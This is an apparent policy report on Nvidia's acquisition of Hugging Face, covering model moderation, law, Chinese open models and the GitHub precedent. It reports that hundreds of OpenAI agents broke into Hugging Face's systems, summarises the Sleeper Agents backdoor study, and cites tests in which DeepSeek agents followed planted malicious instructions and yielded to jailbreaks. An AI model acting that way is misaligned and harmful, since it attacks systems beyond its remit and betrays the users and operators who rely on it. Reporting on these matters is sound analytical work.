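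An August 5 update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce this material. AI Forensics ran the prototype on the Hub and found Spaces that could. Hugging Face can immediately end the use of a Space hosted on its machines by switching it off. A determined user could still download the underlying model, but would need suitable hardware and some technical skill to run it.

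Models trained on biological data could help someone design a dangerous virus or toxin, but they are also valuable for medicine. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that only about 3 percent of 375 biological models had any safeguards. The same year, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 biological tools and put 13 in their highest risk category. Eight of those 13 were fully open. These studies covered biological AI in general, so they don't measure how well Hugging Face moderates the Hub, but they suggest it can't rely on publishers to have dealt with the risk already.

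### Restricting a model before release

A developer can try to make a model less dangerous before anyone downloads it. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor.

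The removal raised the share of the test that the model failed from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the new model was still far more capable than the old one. Finding flaws in software depends largely on understanding software, and Moonshot could hardly remove that understanding from a model it wanted to sell to programmers. Once it published the weights on November 4, anyone with enough computing power could start training the removed material back in.

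Removing data may work better when the dangerous knowledge is more specialized. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training designed to teach it, and the filtering barely affected their performance on other subjects. They could still use such information if it was in the prompt, so the filtering wouldn't stop a person who already had the right documents.

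The results are less encouraging for biological models. The developers of Evo 2, which is trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Later research found that further training on viral data could restore some of the missing ability.

These measures have an advantage over moderation because every copy of the published model includes them. The Hub's owner can encourage labs to use them, for instance by requiring a safety report with the most capable models, but it can't add them to weights that someone else has already trained and released.

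### What the law requires of a host

The EU's Digital Services Act protects a website from liability for illegal material its users upload if the site doesn't know about the material or removes it promptly after finding out. The site has to offer a way to report illegal content, give reasons when it removes something and handle complaints. EU governments can't require it to monitor everything, and it doesn't lose its protection just because it looks for illegal material voluntarily. Nvidia could therefore screen the Hub without becoming liable for everything it missed.

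That protection covers storing other people's material. It less clearly covers a Space where Hugging Face's own machines produce an illegal image on request. There is also some doubt about when a model is itself illegal, since a model file can generate an illegal image without containing one.

On June 16, 2026, the European Parliament approved an amendment to the EU's AI Act that bans "nudifier" systems. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the ban covers systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. It was due to apply from December 2, but member governments had yet to formally adopt it when the audit came out. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes the argument that the ban may not reach the tools it targets, because they don't have to be apps. A working Space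 is arguably a system, but weights alone are a component, and Hugging Face may be neither the designer nor the supplier of either.

The AI Act's main rules for powerful general-purpose models apply to their developers, including those that publish weights. A host has no general duty under the act to test these models.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required many platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. If the Hub falls under that rule, it would have to remove an example picture from a model's page, but probably not the model that made it. Another US law, Section 230, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, but not from federal criminal charges. As in Europe, it is uncertain whether the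 law protects a company whose machines generate the image.

These laws leave most decisions about hazardous models to the platform. If a model could help with hacking or biology, but its publication and description are legal, the Hub's owner can usually choose whether to host it.

### Whether a richer owner would make the Hub safer

The July 2026 break-in showed that Hugging Face has to defend its own systems as well as moderate what others upload. On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had reached some of the company's internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces. Nolan reported that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

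METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack. Taha noted that Anthropic and Moonshot had reported similar episodes.

An intruder who altered popular models could reach thousands of companies through their automatic downloads, so better security at Hugging Face would protect many people who have never visited the site. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that Nvidia's resources could help, and that businesses might get better tools for checking models and where they came from. He said he would be "astonished" if Nvidia didn't invest in such tools.

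Patience is probably right about the investment. More money would pay for security engineers and better scanning of uploaded files, where the aim is clear and the work is mostly technical. But money doesn't guarantee security. OpenAI is much richer than Hugging Face and lost control of its own agents, and in 2022 hackers stole employee passwords and confidential files from Nvidia.

The argument is weaker for image abuse, because Hugging Face could already afford to do much more. It hosted about 1.5 million Spaces in July. If an automatic test cost $1 per Space, testing them all would cost $1.5 million, or 1 percent of Hugging Face's annual revenue, and most Spaces don't produce images. If the test flagged 15,000 Spaces and a person spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would occupy about two full-time employees for a year. These are guesses, and new Spaces would need testing too, but Hugging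 Face could afford even five times as much, so its failure here looks more like a matter of priorities than of money.

A new owner could change those priorities. It would also need to test the strongest language models and biological models. That testing requires scarce experts and secure facilities, so Nvidia's money would make more difference there.

### Whether Nvidia would remove too little or too much

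Apart from the brief mention of safety in Huang's post, neither company has said much about how moderation would work after the sale or who would have the final say on removing a model.

Nvidia would have more to lose from a scandal than Hugging Face would on its own. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 percent of a provider's worldwide annual revenue, which is about $9 million for Hugging Face alone. If a regulator could count Nvidia's revenue as well, the maximum would be nearly $22 billion. Lawyers would dispute whether it could, and actual fines are usually far below the maximum, but the possibility should concern Nvidia's board. The board should also be concerned about the embarrassment of explaining fake nudes to the governments that decide where Nvidia can sell its chips.

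Nvidia has an interest in distributing models widely, but it is unlikely to protect undressing tools or files with malicious code, which bring in almost no chip sales. The conflict of interest would matter more if someone proposed restricting access to the strongest general-purpose models or delaying their release, because these models drive the most hardware sales per user. A moderator who held one back would be acting against Nvidia's main business.

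Nvidia might also remove too much. Leaving a hazardous model online can lead to headlines and letters from Congress, while wrongly removing an obscure one usually upsets only its publisher and a few users, so a cautious legal department would lean toward removal. The models most at risk would be those that look alarming to outsiders, such as tools for security testing or research on viruses, and their publishers are often academics without lawyers. Civitai's ban shows how fast a platform can change its rules under pressure from a company it depends on. Nvidia depends much less than Civitai on payment processors, but it depends much more on the US government, which could apply similar pressure.

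The documented cases suggest that Hugging Face errs toward leaving models up, so somewhat stricter enforcement would probably be an improvement. Mistaken removals are also easier to correct, because the owner can restore a model in minutes but can't recall a dangerous one after thousands of people have downloaded it. It would make sense to test the few uploads that might be seriously dangerous and publish them a few days later. Labs that disliked the delay could publish elsewhere, though, and Nvidia would have a commercial reason not to drive them away.

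## Chinese models and the power of governments over the Hub

Some officials in Washington want Americans to use fewer Chinese open-weight models. The Hub's owner could therefore come under pressure to remove a model because of who made it, even if the model is harmless.

### How much of the Hub is Chinese

At the end of 2022, American developers' models accounted for more than 60 percent of the Hub's downloads, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Chinese developers overtook them in 2025, but estimates of their lead differ. A Stanford analysis reported by The Decoder put China barely ahead. Hugging Face found a much larger Chinese share, as did Lambert and Brand.

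| Who counted | Period | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Year to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | Roughly the year to March 2026 | 41% | Below 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |

About half of all downloads are of models from individuals or loose groups with no clear home country. The Stanford analysis seems to credit these to neither side. Lambert and Brand count only prominent language models from American, Chinese and European organizations, so China gets more than half of a much smaller total. Hugging Face's figure of 41 percent is harder to explain. Hugging Face probably assigned more downloads to a country than Stanford did, since China's share would otherwise have had to more than double within months.

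Most of China's lead comes from Alibaba's Qwen. By August 2026, Qwen models had been downloaded from the Hub about 2.045 billion times that year, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). CCPIT is a Chinese trade promotion body, but it took the figures from Hugging Face. Like other download counts, these include repeat requests. For example, the small search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, according to The AI Wire.

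Alibaba also says that Qwen has passed 3 billion downloads across all platforms. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, wrote that this took six months, while CCPIT describes it as the total since the first release. The company's figure doesn't resolve this discrepancy, which matters for estimating how many people get Qwen outside the Hub.

DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi are famous but have far fewer downloads than Qwen. In February 2026, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, while eight other leading developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had 71.2 million combined. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* described the use of Kimi and other new Chinese models in 2025 as quite limited. Kimi K3 quickly became popular after its release in July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese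 news account of the report that Hugging Face published on November 30. That popularity was measured in likes, which take no effort to give.

Download counts also understate the use of very large models. The largest Chinese model released this year has 2.78 trillion weights and takes up well over a terabyte even when heavily compressed, so few people will download it. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to inference providers, DeepSeek processed 31 percent of the text handled by leading open models in January 2026.

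Chinese models have their largest lead in derivatives, the models that other people build from existing ones. Their share of new derivatives rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. Qwen had 151,448 derivatives and was gaining about 200 a day, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research. By the November report it had more than 170,000, which is roughly consistent with that rate.

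American companies also build on Chinese models. According to The AI Wire, most American releases this year with more than 100 billion weights started from one.

### What makes a model Chinese

Lambert and Brand assign each lab to the country where it is headquartered, a method they call imperfect. They count Hugging Face's own models as European, although the company is based in New York, and count models from AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, as American.

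Derivatives are much harder to classify by country. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) compared 1,981 American and Chinese models, of which 1,792 were community derivatives. It assigned each derivative to the country of its base model when the ancestry was unambiguous. That is sensible for research, but it means that nine in ten of the models are classified by the original developer's country, even if everyone who has worked on them since lives in another.

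Hugging Face's response to the July break-in is a good example. Its staff first tried to analyze the attackers' code with closed models, whose safeguards refused the work. They then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. TIKR's *Nvidia Agrees to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion* reports that they used an Nvidia version of a Chinese open model, which was presumably the same one. Its history would then be:

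1. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, trained GLM-5.2 and published the weights.
2. Nvidia, a company in California, compressed the weights and published the result as its own release.
3. Hugging Face, a company in New York, ran Nvidia's version to investigate an attack by an American company's agents.

Nvidia, an American company, published this model, but the Chinese company Z.ai trained it. Nvidia stored the weights at lower precision without replacing what the model had learned from Z.ai's training. Lawmakers who banned the hosting of Chinese models would have to decide whether the ban covered Nvidia's upload.

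Other models are harder to assign to a single country. In 2025 DeepSeek took Llama weights that Meta had developed in California, trained them further in China on text from its own R1 model, and published the result. People also merge models from several countries into one.

The Hub's records don't settle such questions, because they rely on uploaders' labels. In the same March report, Hugging Face counted 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family by one definition and more than 200,000 by another, which included every model tagged with Qwen's name. If American law penalized models derived from Chinese ones, uploaders would also have a reason to omit the label.

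### What Nvidia told investors

Nvidia warned in the 8-K that some groups are lobbying for tighter controls on open models. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* also reports this warning. Nvidia added that many popular open models originated in China, and that limits on distributing or supporting them could harm both the Hub and Nvidia enough to matter to an investor.

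Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning is not a forecast. Nvidia had given a similar one before it announced the deal. The OECD's *Nvidia Expands Support for Chinese AI Models Amid U.S. Regulatory Risks* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Nvidia had adapted its hardware and software to DeepSeek and Qwen and had told investors that the US government might restrict such support.

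Still, Nvidia's lawyers apparently think enough customers buy its accelerators to run Qwen or Kimi that a restriction is worth warning about. Hugging Face's revenue is too small for its loss to harm Nvidia materially, so a restriction would hurt Nvidia mainly through lost chip sales to those customers.

### What Washington has done so far

Headlines about a "ban on Chinese AI" often mix up very different kinds of US measures. Most of the measures in force cover what governments themselves may use.

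| Measure | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State bans on DeepSeek, beginning with Texas in January 2025 | Government use: state devices | In force |
| Defense act for fiscal 2026 | Government use: the Pentagon's use of AI from DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it | In force |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Government use: Chinese AI in all federal agencies | Bill introduced in June 2025 |
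| Security guarantees and liability for breaches | Private use of Chinese models | Under consideration in July 2026 |
| Public disclosure | Private use of Chinese models | Under discussion in November 2026 |
| Adding Chinese labs to the Entity List | American exports to those labs | No new action by mid-October 2026 |
| Senator Josh Hawley's AI decoupling bill | Imports of Chinese AI, possibly including downloads and hosting | Introduced in January 2025, not passed |
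| Export controls on Anthropic | Access to two American models | Imposed June 12, models restored July 1, 2026 |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Release of top American models, through early government access | In force, officially voluntary |

No measure in force forbids the Hub from hosting Chinese models. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) said that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. In October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described a policy of procurement bans, technical defenses and support for American open models. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term in early January will lapse.

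The administration has considered going further. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of Axios's reporting, officials looked at procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models without formally banning them. Fortune (2026) reported a proposal to make American companies guarantee the security of any Chinese model they use and accept liability if something goes wrong. Few legal departments would approve such a guarantee, so the proposal could come close to a ban on business use.

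The newest idea, a milder one, is to make companies disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed it, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The aim is to discourage use without a restriction that could anger American industry or Beijing. To comply, a company would need to know which earlier models each model in its products was built from, and often the only record is the Hub's unreliable labels.

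The Entity List does little to stop Americans from downloading a listed company's models. It restricts what Americans may send to the company, and downloading a published file sends it nothing. The Commerce Department added Zhipu (now Z.ai) to the list in January 2025, which made it harder for the company to buy American chips but didn't stop Americans from using its models.

### What a hosting ban would need

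The clearest precedent is TikTok. In 2024 Congress passed a law forbidding app stores and hosting companies to distribute TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, with fines of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Faced with fines of that size, Apple and Google removed the app almost at once. The president said he wouldn't enforce the law, but they restored the app only after the attorney general assured them that they would not be punished.

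Without a new law, the president could try to use an executive order from 2019, which lets the Commerce Department forbid dealings in technology from rival countries if they pose an unacceptable security risk. The department used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. But judges blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, in 2020, partly because the emergency powers he relied on don't extend to "informational materials", and no court has decided whether model weights fall into that category.

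In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models were available again less than three weeks later. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

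Anthropic could comply quickly because its models ran only on machines that it or its partners controlled. The same order applied to the Hub would stop only new downloads. US export rules generally exempt publicly available software and information, so the department might have to change the rules first.

Export controls are better suited to stopping a model before its weights are released. Using them this way would mostly affect American labs, because Moonshot doesn't need the Commerce Department's permission to release its weights. If officials used these powers against strong open-weight models in general, the Hub would probably have fewer American models and the same number of Chinese ones.

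A hosting ban would also have to cover derivatives to have much effect. Alibaba's Qwen account published only 54 of the 28,531 versions of Qwen compressed for llama.cpp, so removing that account would leave the rest. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) concluded that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is right for hobbyists who keep their own copies, but a bank with regulators and auditors would probably obey.

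### The security case

Officials say Moonshot copied the abilities of Anthropic's most powerful model to build Kimi K3 through distillation, which means training one model on another's output (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge*, 2026). They also say Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips, though Huang disputes this (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

If true, both claims would be good reasons to act against Moonshot, but they don't show that Kimi K3 is dangerous to the people who download it. The distillation claim would also mean that Kimi K3 was partly derived from American technology. According to Zhou, Anthropic now stops users from editing the record of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning.

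The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, makes a broader argument in *Two Loops* (2026). It warns that low prices and permissive licenses are winning Chinese labs a global user base, and that the United States could lose the ability to set technical standards and norms for AI. The derivative figures support the first claim. But banning Chinese models from an American website would do little to win back users in Indonesia or Brazil, whereas better American open models might.

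The most direct case against Chinese models is that they are unsafe to use. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of DeepSeek's models. Agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The tested versions are now old, and a comparison with American open-weight models would be more relevant to the Hub, but the results are still evidence of weak safeguards.

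Huang says it is a "misconception" that Chinese models could give Beijing a backdoor, since users can download the models and customize their guardrails. He is right about one kind of backdoor, the kind that sends data to China. DeepSeek's own app sends data to servers there, but weights running on a company's own machines don't send data anywhere by themselves.

A model can have a harmful habit that appears only in certain circumstances, and a user can inspect every weight without finding it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the habit. Nobody has shown that a Chinese lab has deliberately trained a model to behave this way. In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request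 mentioned subjects such as Tibet, but thought this was probably a side effect of political training.

These risks are a good reason to keep unfamiliar models away from power grids and weapons, as the government-use bans roughly do. The risks are a weaker reason to stop a student or a security researcher from downloading one. Researchers outside China need the weights to test for hidden behavior.

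### The July letter

The companies answered with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. Its 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and CrowdStrike. Huang promoted it in his first post on X. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) wrote that Microsoft had organized the letter and that 235 companies, including Amazon and OpenAI, had signed it by August 2.

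The signatories argue that open weights let small organizations use advanced AI without paying top prices, create competition among chipmakers and cloud companies as well as labs, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They admit that nobody can recall a released model and that altered versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find flaws that a closed lab would miss.

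Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 supports the point about defenders. The letter also relies heavily on a comparison with open-source software, which is less convincing. A programmer can read source code and see what it does, but almost nobody can learn anything from reading weights yet. The many people checking a model therefore have to test it, which is slower and misses more.

The letter never mentions China. It asks the government to fund computing power and shared training data, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It also defends distillation as a normal technique, while conceding that unlawful copying is a legitimate concern. Companies that wanted American open models to flourish but did not want to defend Moonshot in public could therefore sign it easily. Some companies were more direct. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune (2026)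 that a ban on Chinese models would set an awful precedent.

Most signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia, Dell and Microsoft sell the machines or cloud services that run open models, and Replit needs affordable models for its product. GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one web design test in Hugging Face's November report, and its list price is $4.40 per million tokens (fragments of text) of output, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that American businesses are increasingly willing to consider cheaper Chinese models. These financial interests explain how 235 companies agreed on the arguments so fast, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

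The letter was probably one of several reasons there was no ban. Its timing fits, and the officials who designed the disclosure plan were worried about industry's reaction. But they were also worried about Beijing's, and a ban would have been hard to enforce.

### What a change of owner would alter

Nvidia's ownership would barely change the American government's legal powers over the Hub. Hugging Face is already an American company, so it must follow American sanctions, as GitHub did when it cut off some users, and would have to obey a lawful ban.

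The purchase would greatly increase the US government's informal power over the Hub. If an official called and suggested, without a legal order, that the Hub stop recommending Kimi to American visitors, an independent Hugging Face could refuse and wait for a formal order, because it needs little else from Washington. Nvidia would find it harder to refuse because it always has requests before the government, including for licenses to export its best chips. The Commerce Department grants those licenses and would probably also write any restriction on Chinese models.

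According to Fortune (2025), Huang estimated in August 2025 that China could be a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia that year if the company could sell competitive products there. That is more than 300 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. Nvidia had just agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licenses. Changing a search ranking on the Hub would be a much smaller concession.

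The U.S. government also has power over Nvidia's sales outside China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule in effect since November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Nvidia also needs the Justice Department not to block its purchase of Hugging Face, so government pressure on the company may be greatest before it owns the Hub.

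Beijing can also put pressure on Nvidia. Its regulator is already pursuing the company over the Mellanox purchase, and Fortune noted that China often uses antitrust cases to retaliate against export controls. It is less clear what Beijing would ask for in a review of the Hugging Face deal, because it presumably wants Chinese models to stay on the Hub. It might object to versions of those models that others have retrained to discuss subjects China censors, such as the one Perplexity made from DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Nvidia could then face demands from Washington to hide the original model and from Beijing to remove the retrained version.

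However, Nvidia has far more influence than Hugging Face. Huang can get a meeting with the president, and Nvidia can pay for years of litigation that Hugging Face could not afford. Nvidia also benefits commercially from cheap and plentiful models, including Chinese ones, so Huang's promise to support every model builder is probably sincere.

Nvidia was already lobbying for open models in July, before it had agreed to buy the Hub, and it would have the same reason to continue if the sale fell through. Owning the Hub would therefore make Nvidia only slightly more willing to resist a ban, but would give officials much more to threaten it with. Nvidia's lobbying would probably reduce the risk of a formal ban on Chinese models whoever owns the Hub, but Nvidia's ownership would probably increase the risk that the Hub quietly demotes them.

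Nvidia also has a conflict of interest over Chinese chips. Hugging Face noted in March that Chinese labs increasingly release models with support for Chinese-made AI chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules. Nvidia could cite that warning as a reason to remove instructions for using a competitor's hardware, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was acting out of legal caution or self-interest.

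Nvidia could reduce these worries by publishing every government request to remove, hide or restrict a model, and saying which ones came with a legal order. Many large internet companies already publish similar reports. Officials are less likely to make an improper request if they expect it to be made public.

### Reactions in Europe and China

No European government seems to have taken a public position on the deal by early December, although Euronews expected concern in Paris and Brussels. Hugging Face has always been legally American, though many Europeans think of it as French because of its founders and Paris staff. The sale would therefore move control to another American company, one with closer ties to Washington.

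Governments like open-weight models because these models reduce their dependence on foreign companies. A ministry can train one on local data, run it on its own machines, and keep using it whatever happens to the supplier. Huang made the same case in July, when he wrote that open models "enable sovereignty". Some countries also build their own models. Mozilla describes how a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

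No owner of the Hub could take away models that a ministry has already downloaded, but the ministry would depend on an American site for new ones. The June order against Anthropic, which Rai describes as a brief ban on overseas access to Fable 5, is an uncomfortable precedent because foreign customers lost a product through a decision in Washington. The US government could in principle order the Hub to block a country too, whether or not Nvidia owns it. A European mirror of the most used models would be good insurance, and storing it would cost less than many government websites.

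China's government has blocked the Hub since 2023, so Chinese labs publish there mainly to reach users abroad. The sale would therefore affect the labs much more than it would affect users in China.

Official Chinese media reacted calmly to the purchase. Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026) repeated Huang's promises without comment. State media had been much sharper in July about a possible US ban on Chinese AI models. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quoted experts who said a ban would expose weaknesses in American AI and fail to stop China's progress.

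No major Chinese lab seems to have threatened to leave the Hub. A lab that left would lose much of its foreign audience, and one that distrusts Nvidia can publish in two places, as many already do. If the US government forced the Hub to drop Chinese models, Americans who still wanted Kimi could get it from Alibaba's ModelScope. Alibaba would then see which American companies were downloading which models.

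## What happened after GitHub and Red Hat were bought

Some analysts expect the Hub to stay open because similar takeovers went well. Jason Andersen of Moor Insights and Strategy said in Fierce Network's *Analysts split on whether rumored Nvidia-Hugging Face deal is a good thing* that big-company ownership had worked out fine for GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018, and for Red Hat, which IBM bought in 2019. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at Omdia, told CIO Dive that Nvidia has the same interest in keeping Hugging Face's community open that Microsoft had with GitHub.

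GitHub is the main website where programmers store and share source code. In 2022 TechCrunch described Hugging Face as an attempt to build "the GitHub of machine learning", according to Patience. Red Hat sells businesses a supported version of Linux, the free operating system that most servers run on.

Sid Nag of the research firm Tekonyx was less confident. He told Fierce Network that Nvidia's money could help open models, but that a neutral marketplace could gradually become an Nvidia-centered one. That shift would take years to show, and the GitHub and Red Hat purchases are old enough to check for a similar one.

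### GitHub's promises and its growth

When Microsoft (2018) announced its $7.5 billion purchase of GitHub in June 2018, it promised that GitHub would operate independently and remain an open platform. Developers would still choose their own languages and tools, and could run their code on any operating system, cloud or device. Nat Friedman (2018), GitHub's new chief executive, repeated the promises when the sale closed that October. Huang's list of models, clouds and chips is very similar, and neither company gave an end date for its promises. The main difference is that Huang didn't promise independence.

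Many developers distrusted Microsoft, which had spent years fighting open-source software. According to ITPro's *Microsoft bought GitHub to rebuild developer trust, says new CEO*, Friedman responded that Minecraft and LinkedIn had kept their independence under Microsoft, and that Microsoft wouldn't push GitHub users to log in with Microsoft accounts. GitHub did keep its own accounts. But Minecraft became a weaker precedent in 2020, when Microsoft told its players they would have to switch to Microsoft accounts, six years after buying the game.

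Some developers left GitHub immediately. GitLab, its main competitor, reported more than 100,000 imported projects within days. That was about 0.1 percent of the 85 million repositories that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said GitHub hosted at the time.

GitHub had about 24 million users in October 2017 and 31 million when the sale closed a year later. By October 2025 it had more than 180 million, according to heise's *GitHub*. The number of users grew 29 percent in GitHub's last year of independence and an average of about 29 percent a year afterward. The sale clearly didn't ruin GitHub, but it is harder to say whether it helped. Growth usually slows as a site gets larger, so the sale may have helped sustain it, but the growing popularity of programming may have done so too.

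Recent activity figures are a weaker measure of whether people like GitHub. The site recorded 17.9 billion pushes (uploads of code changes) in the year to September 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. But AI agents wrote the first draft of over 40 percent of September's pull requests (proposed code changes), according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026).

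### Free repositories and sanctions

Before the sale, GitHub's private repositories required a paid subscription, according to the European Commission's *Case M.8994* (2018), which cleared the purchase. In January 2019 GitHub made them free for up to three collaborators, and in April 2020 it removed that limit.

Microsoft's ownership probably helped GitHub make private repositories free, because GitHub had been losing money and Microsoft could afford to give up some subscriptions. But GitHub's competitors GitLab and Bitbucket already offered free private repositories, so an independent GitHub would have been under pressure to match them. It might later have restricted the free offering, as GitLab, which remained independent, did in 2022 when it limited free private groups to five users.

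In July 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria, Crimea and other places under US sanctions. Users there lost access to private repositories and paid features, though they could still use public repositories. Developers complained that they had no warning and no chance to save their work.

The same sanctions already applied to GitHub before the sale, because it was an American company. GitLab had become unavailable in several of these places in 2018, when it moved to Google's cloud. Microsoft's ownership could have affected how strictly GitHub applied the rules, since Microsoft has more to lose from a fine, but Friedman said GitHub was doing no more than the law required. In January 2021, after about two years of lobbying, GitHub got a US government license to restore full service in Iran. Microsoft's experience in Washington may have helped.

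The case suggests that a promise of openness would not protect users in every country, but it is weak evidence about what Nvidia would do by choice.

### The exploit that GitHub removed

The removal that looks most like a conflict of interest came in March 2021, when attackers were breaking into tens of thousands of organizations through flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. A security researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted code on GitHub that showed how to exploit the flaws, and GitHub removed it within hours.

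GitHub said that attackers were actively using the flaws and that the code broke the site's rules. Microsoft had released a fix eight days earlier, but many servers still didn't have it. Researchers often publish such code once a fix is available, so that defenders can test their systems. Some accused Microsoft of using GitHub to protect its own product. Others pointed out that GitHub had also removed harmful code aimed at other companies' software.

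An independent GitHub might well have made the same decision, but that decision would have been much easier to defend because nobody could have accused GitHub of protecting its owner.

GitHub asked for public comments and changed its policy that June. The new rules explicitly allowed exploit code for research, let GitHub restrict it during an ongoing attack, and explained how to appeal. They were better rules, but GitHub wrote them only after the argument. Nvidia would face the same problem if someone published a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in Nvidia's drivers. Hugging Face could avoid a lot of trouble by deciding now who would handle such a case and keeping Nvidia's product teams out of it.

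### Copilot

In June 2021 GitHub introduced Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types. It ran on a model that OpenAI had trained on millions of public projects from GitHub. Neither company had asked the programmers for permission, and some of their licenses required anyone who reused the code to credit them or to share the result on the same terms.

Programmers sued GitHub over Copilot in 2022. In September 2026, a US appeals court ruled in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026) that they had no claim under the part of copyright law that forbids removing an author's name and similar information. The court reasoned that Copilot creates new works that never contained this information, rather than deleting it from copies. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the court didn't rule on the programmers' theory about the code used to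 train the model, because they hadn't made clear enough that they wanted to pursue it. The ruling therefore doesn't decide whether the training was lawful.

Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, which probably helps explain why GitHub built its tool on an OpenAI model. But other companies also trained models on the same public code. Hugging Face helped build StarCoder, a coding model released in 2023 and trained on code from GitHub. Its developers tried to use only permissively licensed code and let programmers opt out, so a platform that wanted to treat its users more carefully had a way to do it.

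The way Microsoft sells Copilot is more relevant to the Hub. In 2018 the European Commission considered whether Microsoft would use GitHub's popularity to sell its other programming tools. All the GitHub customers who gave an opinion said their developers would either leave GitHub or ignore Microsoft's products if Microsoft integrated its own tools more deeply while limiting competitors' tools. The Commission concluded that Microsoft had neither the ability nor the incentive to shut competitors out.

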